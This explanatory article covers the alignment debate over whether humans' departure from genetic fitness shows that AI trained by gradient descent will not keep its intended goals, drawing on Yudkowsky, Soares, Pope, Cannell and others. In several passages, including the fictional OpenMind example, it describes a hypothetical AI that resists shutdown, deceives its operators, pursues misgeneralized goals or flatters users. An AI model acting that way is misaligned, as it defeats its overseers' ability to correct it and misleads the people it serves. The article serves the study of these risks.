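# The dispute over human evolution as evidence that trained AI values will not generalize

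## Natural selection, gradient descent and the comparison between them

Human evolution is disputed evidence in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, yet people use contraception and pursue many goals that do not lead to descendants. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, argued from this history that a highly capable AI will not keep to the goals its developers trained it to pursue. Quintin Pope replied that natural selection differs too much from neural network training to support that conclusion. Jacob Cannell argued that the history itself does not support it, because the evolution of human intelligence greatly increased reproductive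 success.

### Inclusive genetic fitness

The biological quantity in the comparison is inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring and through its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964. Counting only an organism's own offspring does not explain a puzzle that had already occupied Charles Darwin. Worker honey bees leave nearly all reproduction to their mother, yet their elaborate working habits persist from one generation to the next. A worker's relatives carry copies of her genes, so a trait that helps them breed can spread even when it leaves the worker with no young of her own.

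Hamilton's rule states the condition in one line. A trait that makes an organism help a relative tends to spread when

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Suppose a bird gives up two chicks to help at her full sister's nest. If the sister raises five extra chicks as a result, rB is 2.5, which is greater than the C of 2, and selection favours helping. If she raises only three extra, rB is 1.5 and selection works against it. For a first cousin, r is 1/8, so selection favours the same sacrifice only if the cousin raises more than sixteen extra chicks.

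Relatedness in this sense measures how much more alike two animals are genetically than two members of the population picked at random, not the total share of DNA they have in common. Siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, even though any two members of a species have more than 99% of their genes in common. Because relatedness is measured against this random baseline, the rule does not predict equal generosity towards the whole species.

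The inequality describes which inherited traits become more common over many generations. It can hold without the bird knowing any of these numbers, and it doesn't specify what happens in her mind when she helps.

### Carrying out adaptations

Before the 1980s biologists often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize IGF. The models were useful for studying how animals forage or choose mates, though few users thought that animals' brains represented fitness. In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected this approach. They argued that selection equips an animal with many specialized adaptations, each tuned to something that correlated with fitness in the ancestral environment, such as food, mates or kin. On their account, the animal carries out these adaptations without calculating fitness.

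Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that natural selection has no direct access to an individual organism in a specific situation, and so cannot tailor its behaviour to that situation. Selection works only through how many copies different inherited designs left in the past. An animal choosing between two fruits can taste at once which is sweeter, but it cannot detect how either choice will affect its number of grandchildren.

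Yudkowsky introduced the idea to an audience interested in AI in an essay of 11 November 2007, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, using the example of human taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. That liking persists in rich countries, where calories are now so plentiful that they do harm. People enjoy ice cream because a scoop of it contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have found. Yudkowsky writes that nobody deliberately pursuing IGF would eat a cookie unless they were starving. The LessWrong Wiki entry adds that if taste buds worked towards fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

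The essay also examines the word "purpose". Yudkowsky separates a screwdriver's cause (a designer who pictured it turning screws) from its shape, its consequences, which may include a cut hand, and its meaning to whoever picks it up and perhaps uses it as a chisel. Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself. He then applies these distinctions to the taste bud. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, which makes the organism want more food like what it just ate. Its consequence today may be overeating and, through fewer dates, fewer children. The statement that taste buds exist to find scarce calories describes their cause, and anyone who takes it as a description of their shape will wrongly predict how people behave when offered ice cream.

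Genes build reward circuitry, the innate systems that mark some experiences as rewarding. This circuitry steers within-lifetime learning, the changes that experience makes to a brain between birth and death. Particular wants, such as a love of chocolate, come from that learning rather than directly from genes.

A biologist can still explain the human sweet tooth by fitness. Fitness explains why the trait exists, while the adaptation itself explains how a person acts. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour while the environment stays the same, but they can differ when it changes, which is the situation the argument about AI concerns.

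### Loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The language models behind current chatbots have billions of them. Developers choose a loss function rather than setting the parameters by hand. This formula turns the network's performance on some data into a single number, the loss, which falls as performance improves. When a language model trains on ordinary text, the loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives a numerical reward, training instead aims for a high expected total reward.

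Gradient descent is the usual method for bringing the loss down. A computer works out, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The training program then moves each parameter a small distance against its slope:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

In this formula θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and η for the step size. As an example, a toy network has one parameter, w, and predicts an answer by multiplying its input by w. Its only training example is the input 2 with the correct answer 6, its loss is the squared error, and w starts at 1. The first prediction is 2, which misses by 4, so the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8 to 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. More steps bring w close to 3, where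 the loss is zero.

Real training does the same for all the parameters at once and repeats it a very large number of times, usually on small random batches of data. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step adjusts the network in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch, regardless of which internal mechanisms produce the improvement. The loss function is part of the training program, not the network, so the network runs without it once training stops.

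Natural selection broadly resembles gradient descent. Both processes repeatedly favour what scores well by some measure, and neither specifies in advance how the thing it produces will work internally. The most contested limit of the comparison is that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of the network that will act, while selection changes a genome, from which each brain must grow and learn afresh.

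### What carries over when conditions change

Training data cover only some of the situations a system will meet. A distribution shift is a change between the situations it trained on and those it meets later. A system generalizes when what it learned in training carries over to the new situations. A skill can carry over even when the aim the developers intended does not.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 if it does not, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in every training maze, so the reward gives no basis for selecting one over the other. If the agent is then put into mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects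 are red, it may go to the blue door, or it may navigate just as reliably and skilfully to a red object that is not a door. In the second case, redness was a proxy that accompanied the rewarded outcome during training, and the agent has misgeneralized, meaning that it acts competently after a distribution shift but pursues something other than what the training was meant to instil.

Including blue doors in the training could fix the problem in the maze example, but Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no such remedy is available for the most dangerous systems. Developers cannot let a system act where a mistake would kill them, observe the result and assign it a loss. They have to train it at a lower, safer level of capability, and its good behaviour must then carry over to conditions it never trained in. He counts the growth of intelligence as itself a drastic distribution shift, because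 a more capable system has options that a weaker one did not have. Neither the maze example nor the definition of gradient descent establishes how well good behaviour survives such a shift, so people cite evolution as evidence.

### The outer objective and the learned values

The vocabulary for the comparison comes largely from the same 2019 paper, whose research MIRI supported. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a designer or training process shaped a system to do from what the system itself tries to achieve, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it well, but it pursues no goal. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible parameters, but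 a network it produces may or may not be one.

When a trained network is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers and possibly two objectives. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. It calls the network a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below") and the network's objective the mesa-objective. Two plainer and slightly broader terms are "outer objective" and "learned values". The outer objective is the quantity by which a selection or training process scores what it produces. The learned values are whatever the resulting mind pursues, with or without an explicit internal search. Programmers write the outer objective, but the learned values are whatever the process found that scored well in training. After training, the system's actions depend only on the learned values, so a distribution shift can reveal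 a difference between the two that training scores never showed.

The paper divides alignment into outer alignment, which means fitting the outer objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment, which means fitting the learned values to the outer objective. An agent is "robustly aligned" if its values match the outer objective across all conditions, and "pseudo-aligned" if they match it only on past training data, like those of the agent that goes to red things.

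Hubinger and colleagues then use biological evolution as an example. To a first approximation, selection favors organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Most organisms, such as plants, merely carry out heuristics that selection gave them. Humans also plan, so they can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. But humans tend not to care how common their alleles (their variants of particular genes) are in the population, and when they plan for their own ends they can do very badly by the standard of IGF, for example by deciding not to have children.

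"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents human evolution as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. A footnote acknowledges that the real situation is more complicated and that the analogy will not "live up to intense scrutiny." A single case can prove that a mismatch between the outer objective and learned values is possible, but it can't establish how often one occurs, and the paper rests its claims about machine learning on other arguments. The later dispute arose because MIRI's writers used the example to support stronger claims.

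### The exchange of 2022 and 2023

According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry, Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 under an earlier name. Soares was his colleague there. The other participants named below wrote from outside the institute, but one of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, also defended the use of evolution as evidence. Most of the exchange took place on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, and on related sites.

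- **5 June 2022.** Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, with human evolution among its examples.
- **By 30 July 2022.** Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, made evolution his central analogy and coined the phrase "sharp left turn" for a predicted point at which an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond training while its alignment does not. MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) presented his post together with Yudkowsky's.
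- **13 August 2022.** Pope replied with *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment*, in which he argued that learning within a human lifetime is the more informative comparison.
- **October 2022.** Soares answered doubts about the biological premise in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.
- **Early 2023.** Pope returned to the subject in a long response to an interview with Yudkowsky, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.
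- **11 April 2023.** Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, extended his case from human values to the sudden growth of human capabilities. The essay later won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which brought it new readers and new replies.
- **Later in 2023.** Mowshowitz objected to Pope's standard of evidence in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a success by the measure of IGF. Kaj Sotala, whose contribution *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse: An opinionated review* lists with the others, questioned whether genetic fitness had ever been the target of selection.

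## The argument from human evolution, premise by premise

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of obstacles to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI here means AI whose abilities are at least as broad as a human's. Human evolution appears in point 15, on how fast capabilities grow, and in point 16, on what training leaves inside a mind.

### Points 15 and 16 of "AGI Ruin"

In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on a loss function, however long or exact the training, does not create an internal copy of that function that the AI will keep pursuing in new surroundings. His evidence is that humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), although natural selection selected their ancestors only for that. He stresses that this criterion was exact and simple, yet the resulting minds wanted other things. He therefore reads the human case as a failure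 of inner alignment, which developers could not fix just by choosing a better target.

He gives two reasons to expect the same from AI. First, it happened "in the only case we know about", meaning the only case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. Second, he thinks theory predicts it, because a real search has limited resources and he expects the first high-scoring solutions it finds to be minds that do what scores well without caring about the score.

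Point 15 adds a claim about timing. Yudkowsky describes the rise of modern humans as a 50,000-year takeoff in which farming began after roughly 40,000 years. He writes that the link between human behaviour and reproductive success survived the start of farming and broke only when a burst of new technology, including contraception, arrived too quickly for selection to respond. People had also begun to reflect more on themselves and to take more of their habits from culture, so many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. Someone who checked on humans every thousand years would, on this account, have found nothing wrong almost fifty times in a row. Yudkowsky expects several AI safeguards to fail together in the same way, late in development, after a sharp gain in capability.

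He also predicts that readers will look for reasons why the history does not carry over to gradient descent, and that they may point out that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than selection. He answers that such readers give great weight to cases in which no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little weight to the single case in which one did. His reply concerns which evidence should count. It doesn't address whether the bottleneck matters, a question Pope's later essays take up directly.

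### Soares's apes

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares starts earlier, with apes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of IGF, because they lacked the abstract reasoning needed to connect eating and sex to their number of descendants. Humans can reason this way and could now eat and mate based on what would increase their IGF, but they kept the old appetites and invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

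Soares observes in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire their brains so that they enjoy food only as far as reproduction requires. Greater intelligence improved humans' understanding of the world but did not change the mismatch between their desires and fitness. He extends this into the post's thesis that capabilities generalize better than alignment.

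### The premises

Neither man lays the argument out in steps, but it comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They pursue things that used to go along with it, such as tasty food, sex and status.
3. The gap did little harm to fitness in the ancestral environment and became visible once human abilities and surroundings had changed.
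4. Training an AI by gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced the gap.
5. Therefore a highly capable AI will not hold to the goals its developers trained it to pursue.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about biology and human history, and people can argue over them without knowing anything about neural networks. Only premise 4 connects them to AI. It requires only that whatever separated human wants from fitness also be present in AI training, even if selection and gradient descent are different kinds of process. A critic of premise 4 therefore has to find a difference between the two that would have prevented this separation.

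Soares concedes one difference of this kind. Human developers can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had, though he does not find current proposals hopeful. The AI researcher Richard Ngo went further in a comment on the post, writing that building AGI will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences. Citing the human example without examining the differences therefore cannot show which proposals would work. Ngo asked Soares which differences he considered biggest, and whether raising a child also counts as a real example of intelligence being developed. If it does, evolution is not the only example, and Pope based his first reply on learning within a lifetime.

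### Why skills should carry over further than goals

Soares's explanation for the human pattern would also apply to AI. He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different training tasks, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every case of counting and sharing apples. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well" that systems tend to slide into from many starting points. The well has a "free parameter", which is the goal the system is optimizing for. The same general competence serves almost any goal, so acquiring it does not determine the goal, and Soares sees no equally strong well that draws an AI's goals towards those its trainers intended.

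Yudkowsky makes the same case at point 21 of *AGI Ruin*. He argues that gradient descent corrects wrong beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions and raise the loss, but does not correct a wrong goal as long as it produces the right behaviour in training. For example, a system that learns by fetching coins for a player in a hundred different games would lose points in all of them if it misjudged distances, and every loss would push towards the same repair. If it came to want coins and had no interest in the player, it would score exactly as well as a system that wanted to serve the player, so no game would expose the difference.

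Competence can also work against what the trainers added. A system can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, so a capable planner with any of those goals has a reason to avoid being switched off. Alignment researchers call this reason instrumental because it concerns a means, not an end. They call a system corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on the training problems, but he expects it to break when the system applies its general arithmetic to very different problems.

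In a 2022 follow-up post, Soares answers objections from imaginary versions of other researchers, warning that he may be misrepresenting the real ones. His imaginary Vivek Hebbar doubts that training favors capability over the intended goals so strongly. He argues that if developers could score actions correctly, every gradient step would teach the AI a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve, and enough training would teach it both. Soares replies that this assumes the capability comes from the training. He expects much of it to come from elsewhere, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and he argues that those later gains would not also correct the AI's goals. The asymmetry therefore depends on a view of where the human leap in capability came from, and Pope disputes that view.

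Soares imagines another objector, who suggests that an AI that starts even roughly near simple attitudes, such as deferring to operators and keeping its impact low, may tend to settle into them. Soares allows that these attitudes may be easier to aim at than the whole of human values. He answers that a simple target does not solve the problem of how to point an AI at it, or how to keep it pointed there as its abilities grow.

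In his comment, Ngo raises a harder question about which abilities an AI would acquire first. He grants that accurate thinking has a common structure, which lets a system solve scientific problems, and that the coherent pursuit of goals has one too, which leads a system to resist shutdown. But he asks why an AI should not acquire something close to the first well before the second. He compares this to matter and energy, which are the same thing at bottom, though people who can harness enormous amounts of energy still cannot use it to make human-sized piles of matter. Soares's own post gives this some support, since he writes that humans far outdo chimpanzees without being very "lawful" thinkers in an absolute sense. If AI could likewise do superhuman science while its pursuit of goals stayed loose, developers might get great use from it before their safeguards came under strain.

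### The OpenMind example

Soares illustrates the danger with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments. The team can describe an objective in English and, with simple training, get a system to pursue it. To make the system accept shutdown, the team trains it to let characters marked as operators remove it from a game. To limit the system's impact, the team trains it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. After the system also learns to answer moral dilemmas as well as it answers other questions, the team decides that alignment was easy after all.

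In the sharp left turn that follows, the system's abilities quickly extend far beyond its training, and only some of what OpenMind taught it carries over. The technique the team used to stop it from persuading itself that bad situations were unlikely still works. But instead of accepting shutdown, the system now aims to avoid it and will deceive its operators if that helps.

The two lessons felt alike to the team because in each case training removed a flaw. In Soares's account, further learning reinforces the first lesson, since judging risks accurately makes a system more competent at whatever it is trying to do. But further learning erodes the second, because letting someone switch the system off interferes with nearly any goal it might have.

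Safety properties that a developer trains one at a time, such as shutdown, low impact and honesty, may not be independent layers of protection, even if each passes its own test. If one incentive works against all of them, or if they hold only at the level of ability at which the developer tested them, they could fail together, as Yudkowsky's point 15 predicts. He also expects that training a weak system against seizing control in a toy setting would produce local patches that a far more capable system would break.

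For the same reason, good test results before the sharp left turn do not reassure Soares. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but sees no reason in this to think that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more likely to replace its hunger drive with calculations of fitness. In response to the charge that this makes his view unfalsifiable, he admits that people already have most of the advance evidence he expects. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds, which he does not specify, without a sharp left turn.

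OpenMind is an invented case, so its outcome is not evidence that real systems would behave this way. Soares stipulates that the leap is too quick for the team to retrain the system during it, and that training for shutdown produced a shallow habit instead of a general willingness to accept correction. He again cites the apes as evidence that such things happen.

### A possibility or a prediction

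The conclusion at number 5 can mean that optimizing for X need not produce a mind that wants X (the possibility claim) or that it usually will not (the prediction). If one training run in a hundred produced an AI with the wrong goal, the possibility claim would be true and the prediction false.

Point 16 contains both a possibility claim and a prediction. Yudkowsky uses the human case to dismiss proposals that assume enough training on the right loss function yields perfect inner alignment. The possibility claim is sufficient for that, because a single counterexample refutes a guarantee. He makes the prediction when he writes of deep reasons to expect the same thing to happen again.

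Soares clearly means the prediction. In his follow-up post he considers an AGI whose only task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal involves no ethics and no deference to operators, and diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a regular lattice. He believes nobody knows how to build even this system. Training would make it good at producing diamond-like things, but after the sharp left turn it would by default do something else, "like how humans wandered off and invented birth control."

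The words "by default" limit the claim to what happens with present methods and no breakthrough. Soares allows that clever ideas might solve the problem, though he thinks a solution is more likely to take real mastery of the subject. Yudkowsky says that none of the problems on his list is impossible to solve in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

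The possibility claim needs less support than the prediction. If selection optimized for fitness and humans do not pursue fitness, the possibility claim holds for at least one outer process, however much gradient descent differs from it. The prediction needs all of premise 4 and a reason to treat one history as typical. Soares's account of the attractor well is meant to supply that reason. The account could in principle hold without any evidence from biology, in which case evolution would only illustrate it. But in 2022 human evolution was the only case Yudkowsky recognized in which an outer process had produced a general intelligence. A successful attack on premise 4 would therefore remove the main observation in the theory's favour without refuting the theory.

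### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the chapter draws on food and the peacock's tail. The chapter extends the old example of the human sweet tooth to sucralose, an artificial sweetener with no calories.

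The new examples illustrate how hard it is to foresee the resulting wants. The commentary *And it was surprisingly good* describes a passage about imaginary aliens who have studied human evolution and taste buds closely. They could work out that people would like something fatty, sweet and salty, but they would not predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and flakes of salt fits that description at least as well. Likewise, someone who knew every detail of an AI's training would still not know what it would do if it gained control of the future.

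In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson takes the book's core claim to be that you can infer little from a mind's origin in selection or training about what it will want outside that context. This unpredictability alone doesn't show that the mind will want something terrible. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that only a vanishingly small share of the drives training could produce are compatible with human flourishing. Human evolution may support the claim of unpredictability, but it gives no estimate of that share.

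The book's online supplement explains how the mismatch arises in more detail than the 2022 posts did. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts from an innate compulsion. A squirrel that hoarded in order to have descendants would need to understand winter, food, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any brain could do that, so selection produced the instinct instead. This expands on the remark at point 16 about which solutions a search finds first. The authors suspect that present-day AI has picked up comparable impulses, such as a drive to flatter users, from training that rewarded flattery. They add that an AI without any crude instincts would still face ambiguous data, because "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" can fit the same training record.

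Another page of the supplement, on why an AI's aims might differ from those rewarded in training, applies this to an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours, and most likely it has a mixture of such preferences. These all produce a red barn in training, but they lead to different behaviour once the AI is more intelligent or can choose its own surroundings.

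This version depends less on sudden change. Yudkowsky's point 15 relied on a fast burst of technology and Soares's post on a sharp left turn, but the barn painter's drives could settle into a new balance gradually. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes the problem in terms of size, saying that a small difference between what people pursued and what kept them healthy became a big one after a "technological upgrade" brought Oreos and Doritos.

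The comparison with biology has also become looser. According to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter discusses the differences between gradient descent and natural selection. The authors now expect complications from any method that grows a mind instead of designing it, including methods with no parallel in biology. This makes premise 4 harder to refute by listing differences. The human case is now used to support a much wider generalization, though it is still only one case. The authors no longer rely on it alone and also cite misbehaviour in recent AI models.

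The supplement also answers people who doubt premise 2 because so many humans want children. It reports an informal online poll that asked whether people would pay a dollar for a million children around the world to each be born with one of the payer's chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 51.1% said yes. The supplement equates the offer with about 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the equivalent is nearer 43,500. When the price was $10,000, 30% accepted. The supplement warns against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing". Even so, a person who pursued fitness above all would have paid either price. The poll is also poor evidence that people care nothing for their genes, because about half of the respondents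 accepted the cheaper offer.

A hopeful reply is that if humans kept some attachment to reproduction, an AI might keep some attachment to human welfare. Soares had already rejected this in his 2023 post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, where he expected that, by default, the outcomes an AI cares about would include nothing good. *A lot of people want kids* answers that people love children and families, not DNA, and would in time give up DNA for a treatment that kept their children healthy. It predicts that if AIs come to care about kindness only in the way humans care about genetic fitness, they will invent a counterpart to birth control, something that satisfies their version of kindness but is worthless to the people it was supposed to benefit.

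## Whether humans departed from fitness, and whether fitness was a goal

A creature can relate to inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can score high on fitness, as a dandelion does when it spreads across a lawn without aiming at anything. It can aim at fitness, as a man would if he spent his life trying to have descendants, even if he had none. Or its traits can exist because they raised fitness in the past, as with the dandelion's floating seeds and the man's taste for sugar. Neither a high score nor a history of selection shows that a creature aims at fitness. In the dispute over the first two premises, Soares writes mainly about the aim, Cannell about the score and Sotala about the history of selection.

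### Offers that a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares, posting as So8res (2022), wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* in response to people who denied that humans had stopped pursuing fitness. He attributes part of the disagreement to people confusing separate claims. He hoped nobody would dispute that humans do not literally optimize for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) and regularly give some of it up for other things they value. His stronger claim is that the future would not be very good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include IGF. He also believes that AIs will not by default share the universe with humanity out of cooperativeness. Some people hope they will, because an AI, like our ancestors, would have to deal with others who treat it according to whether they can trust it. Soares calls this wishful thinking but defers the argument.

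Soares supports the modest claim with a series of imaginary offers. In one, a stranger says that enjoying scenery and art is an inefficient way to have descendants, and offers to replace the enjoyment with a module. The module would do the same useful work, such as making a person settle where food is plentiful, but through more farsighted calculations. If losing a taste for art would put off potential mates, the stranger will also make the person more attractive, by just enough to compensate. Someone who aimed only at inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) would accept. Soares would not, and he doubts that readers who refuse have first worked out the effect on their offspring and their relatives' offspring.

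Soares also considers a harsher offer, to die now and have his atoms rearranged into something that maximizes the fitness of his genes. For a true fitness maximizer, this would be close to the best possible offer. Soares would refuse it, but he would accept death if the replacement pursued his coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. His refusal is therefore not simply due to a fear of dying.

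Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would dramatically raise a person's inclusive genetic fitness, since selection would probably have found it already. The alignment researcher Alex Turner doubted this. He argued that selection could have missed such improvements because it cannot act directly on high-level mental traits, such as a readiness to cheat on a partner under particular conditions.

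Martin Randall, a commenter, objected to the method. Agreeing to such offers would usually harm a person's standing, and with it their fitness, so a mind that did aim at IGF would also say no. It might even believe its own answer, because people deceive themselves when honesty would hurt them. Refusals therefore do little to show which of the two hypotheses is right, and people's actual behavior is better evidence.

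### Tekofsky's objection and its withdrawal

Shoshannah Tekofsky, another commenter, disputed even the modest claim. She knew people, most of them women, who made all their major decisions with the quality and number of their children in mind. Some waited for a better partner even though this used up fertile years. She admitted that they were a small minority and called humans "mediocre IGF maximizers", which she attributed to an environment that had changed too fast for selection to keep up.

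The replies described ways to increase fitness that even these parents don't pursue. Ben Pace pointed out that a woman could have her eggs removed and stored and pay other women to carry the pregnancies. He guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way and that a few could have tens of thousands. If people aimed at fitness, he would expect a large market in such pregnancies. Rob Bensinger asked about parents who work to make their children happy and prosperous. Richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, so the fittest strategy might be to raise many poor children with few options. He argued that a parent who aimed at inclusive genetic fitness would at least find this tempting, and that revulsion would be a strange reaction.

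Tekofsky answered that society would condemn a woman who hired surrogates on that scale, and perhaps her children too. She added that fear and other emotions limit which plans a person can carry out. In a separate essay, she rewrote Soares's offers in a gentler form. One was a pill that makes people crave exactly the food their bodies need. Another was a genie who has found someone their perfect mate, but the mate will die if ever exposed to fine art. She expected most people without a partner to want to meet the mate, and most people to take at least one of her pills. One reader would happily have taken the food pill to lose weight and live longer, but had not thought about having more children. Whether someone accepts or refuses an offer that raises fitness therefore does not prove whether fitness is their aim.

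She soon withdrew the essay's title and its point but left the text online. She explained that she had used "optimizer" in the everyday sense of someone who makes their best attempt, whereas Soares meant it strictly. In her sense, a person is still optimizing even if they know the best course but are too frightened to take it.

Under another test from the discussion, an optimizer need not be perfect, but it must keep searching inventively, without a stopping point, for ways to get much more of its target. Parents worry about dangers to their children and take obvious chances to protect them, but they rarely try to devise new ways of spreading their genes. To separate motive from skill, one commenter imagined a man of average intelligence whom a mutation has left caring only about reproduction. He looks for unprotected sex every night, which is a poor plan, but when he learns that a sperm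 bank would bring him more children, he immediately gives up sex to save his sperm. He is a fitness maximizer who plans badly, and the commenter doubted that real men with many children would make the same trade.

Tekofsky had also described how, in her first pregnancy, she began to feel part of an organism stretching across generations. A reader replied that this change counts against her original view, because someone who had aimed at IGF all along would already have felt the same way about her cousins, only less strongly. Based on relatedness, a cousin would have mattered a quarter as much as a child. The feeling that began in pregnancy looks more like a mother's love, which exists because it raised fitness but is not a concern for fitness itself.

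### Sperm banks

The behaviour people cite most often is sperm donation. If men aimed at inclusive genetic fitness, they would pay sperm banks to take their sperm, but the banks pay the donors, as a commenter called TekhneMakre noted under Soares's post. Some regular donors have hundreds of children, and a critic of Sotala's later essay estimated that a typical man could increase his fitness by more than 10,000% by becoming one of them.

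Randall looked into how sperm donation works in practice and found the example weaker than it first appears. Sperm banks accept between 1% and 10% of applicants, and customers then pass over a substantial fraction of the men accepted. Donors must donate regularly and abstain from orgasm between donations, which makes it harder to find a partner. Most men therefore could not father hundreds of children this way. But if an applicant has a 5% chance of acceptance and accepted donors average 20 children, applying produces one extra child on average (0.05 × 20), a large gain for the effort of taking a test. Randall still counted the example as evidence against fitness maximization, and TekhneMakre asked how many men had ever had their sperm tested.

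Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm come closer to the imaginary mutant. But the essayist Gwern observed that none of the doctors he had read about tried to persuade or bribe colleagues to use them as the only donor. Nor did any of them spend their savings on a dozen surrogate pregnancies, which would have required only money. So if premise 2 is about what people aim at, it holds for nearly everyone, including most people who badly want children.

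### Humans as an evolutionary success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell measures success by how many copies exist of the genes that define the species. He thinks the aim is the wrong thing to examine. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, which are among our closest living relatives. If there are 300,000 wild chimpanzees, people outnumber them by roughly 27,000 to one.

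Cannell defines failure as a species becoming too intelligent to keep reproducing and dying out. If this were common, he would expect to find traces of it, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by relatives of the elephant. He acknowledges a selection effect, since nobody would be here to discuss the matter if our own ancestors had failed in this way. The missing ruins are also weak evidence because, as someone suggested in the comments, human-like intelligence may be rare, or the first species to reach it may transform its planet before another gets the chance.

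He accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", which is to criticize one detail of a design and ignore how well the whole performs. He argues that brains that only calculated IGF would probably have been a bad design, and that the human mixture of drives worked extremely well. He adds that some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, did aim at something close to fitness, and that genes encouraging this attitude would have become more common if the other drives had begun to fail.

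TekhneMakre replied that Cannell used the wrong measure. Selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the total number of copies. Suppose a gene helps its carriers a little but harms the whole species as it spreads. While the gene is rare, carriers average 1.1 surviving offspring and non-carriers 1.0. Once it is common, the averages drop to 0.88 and 0.8. Carriers still leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene keeps spreading while the population shrinks. A gene with the reverse effects would disappear even though it made the species more numerous. The two measures roughly agree only while a species is expanding into unused territory. When people knowingly pass up chances to increase their genes' share, they depart from what selection favours, no matter how many people there are.

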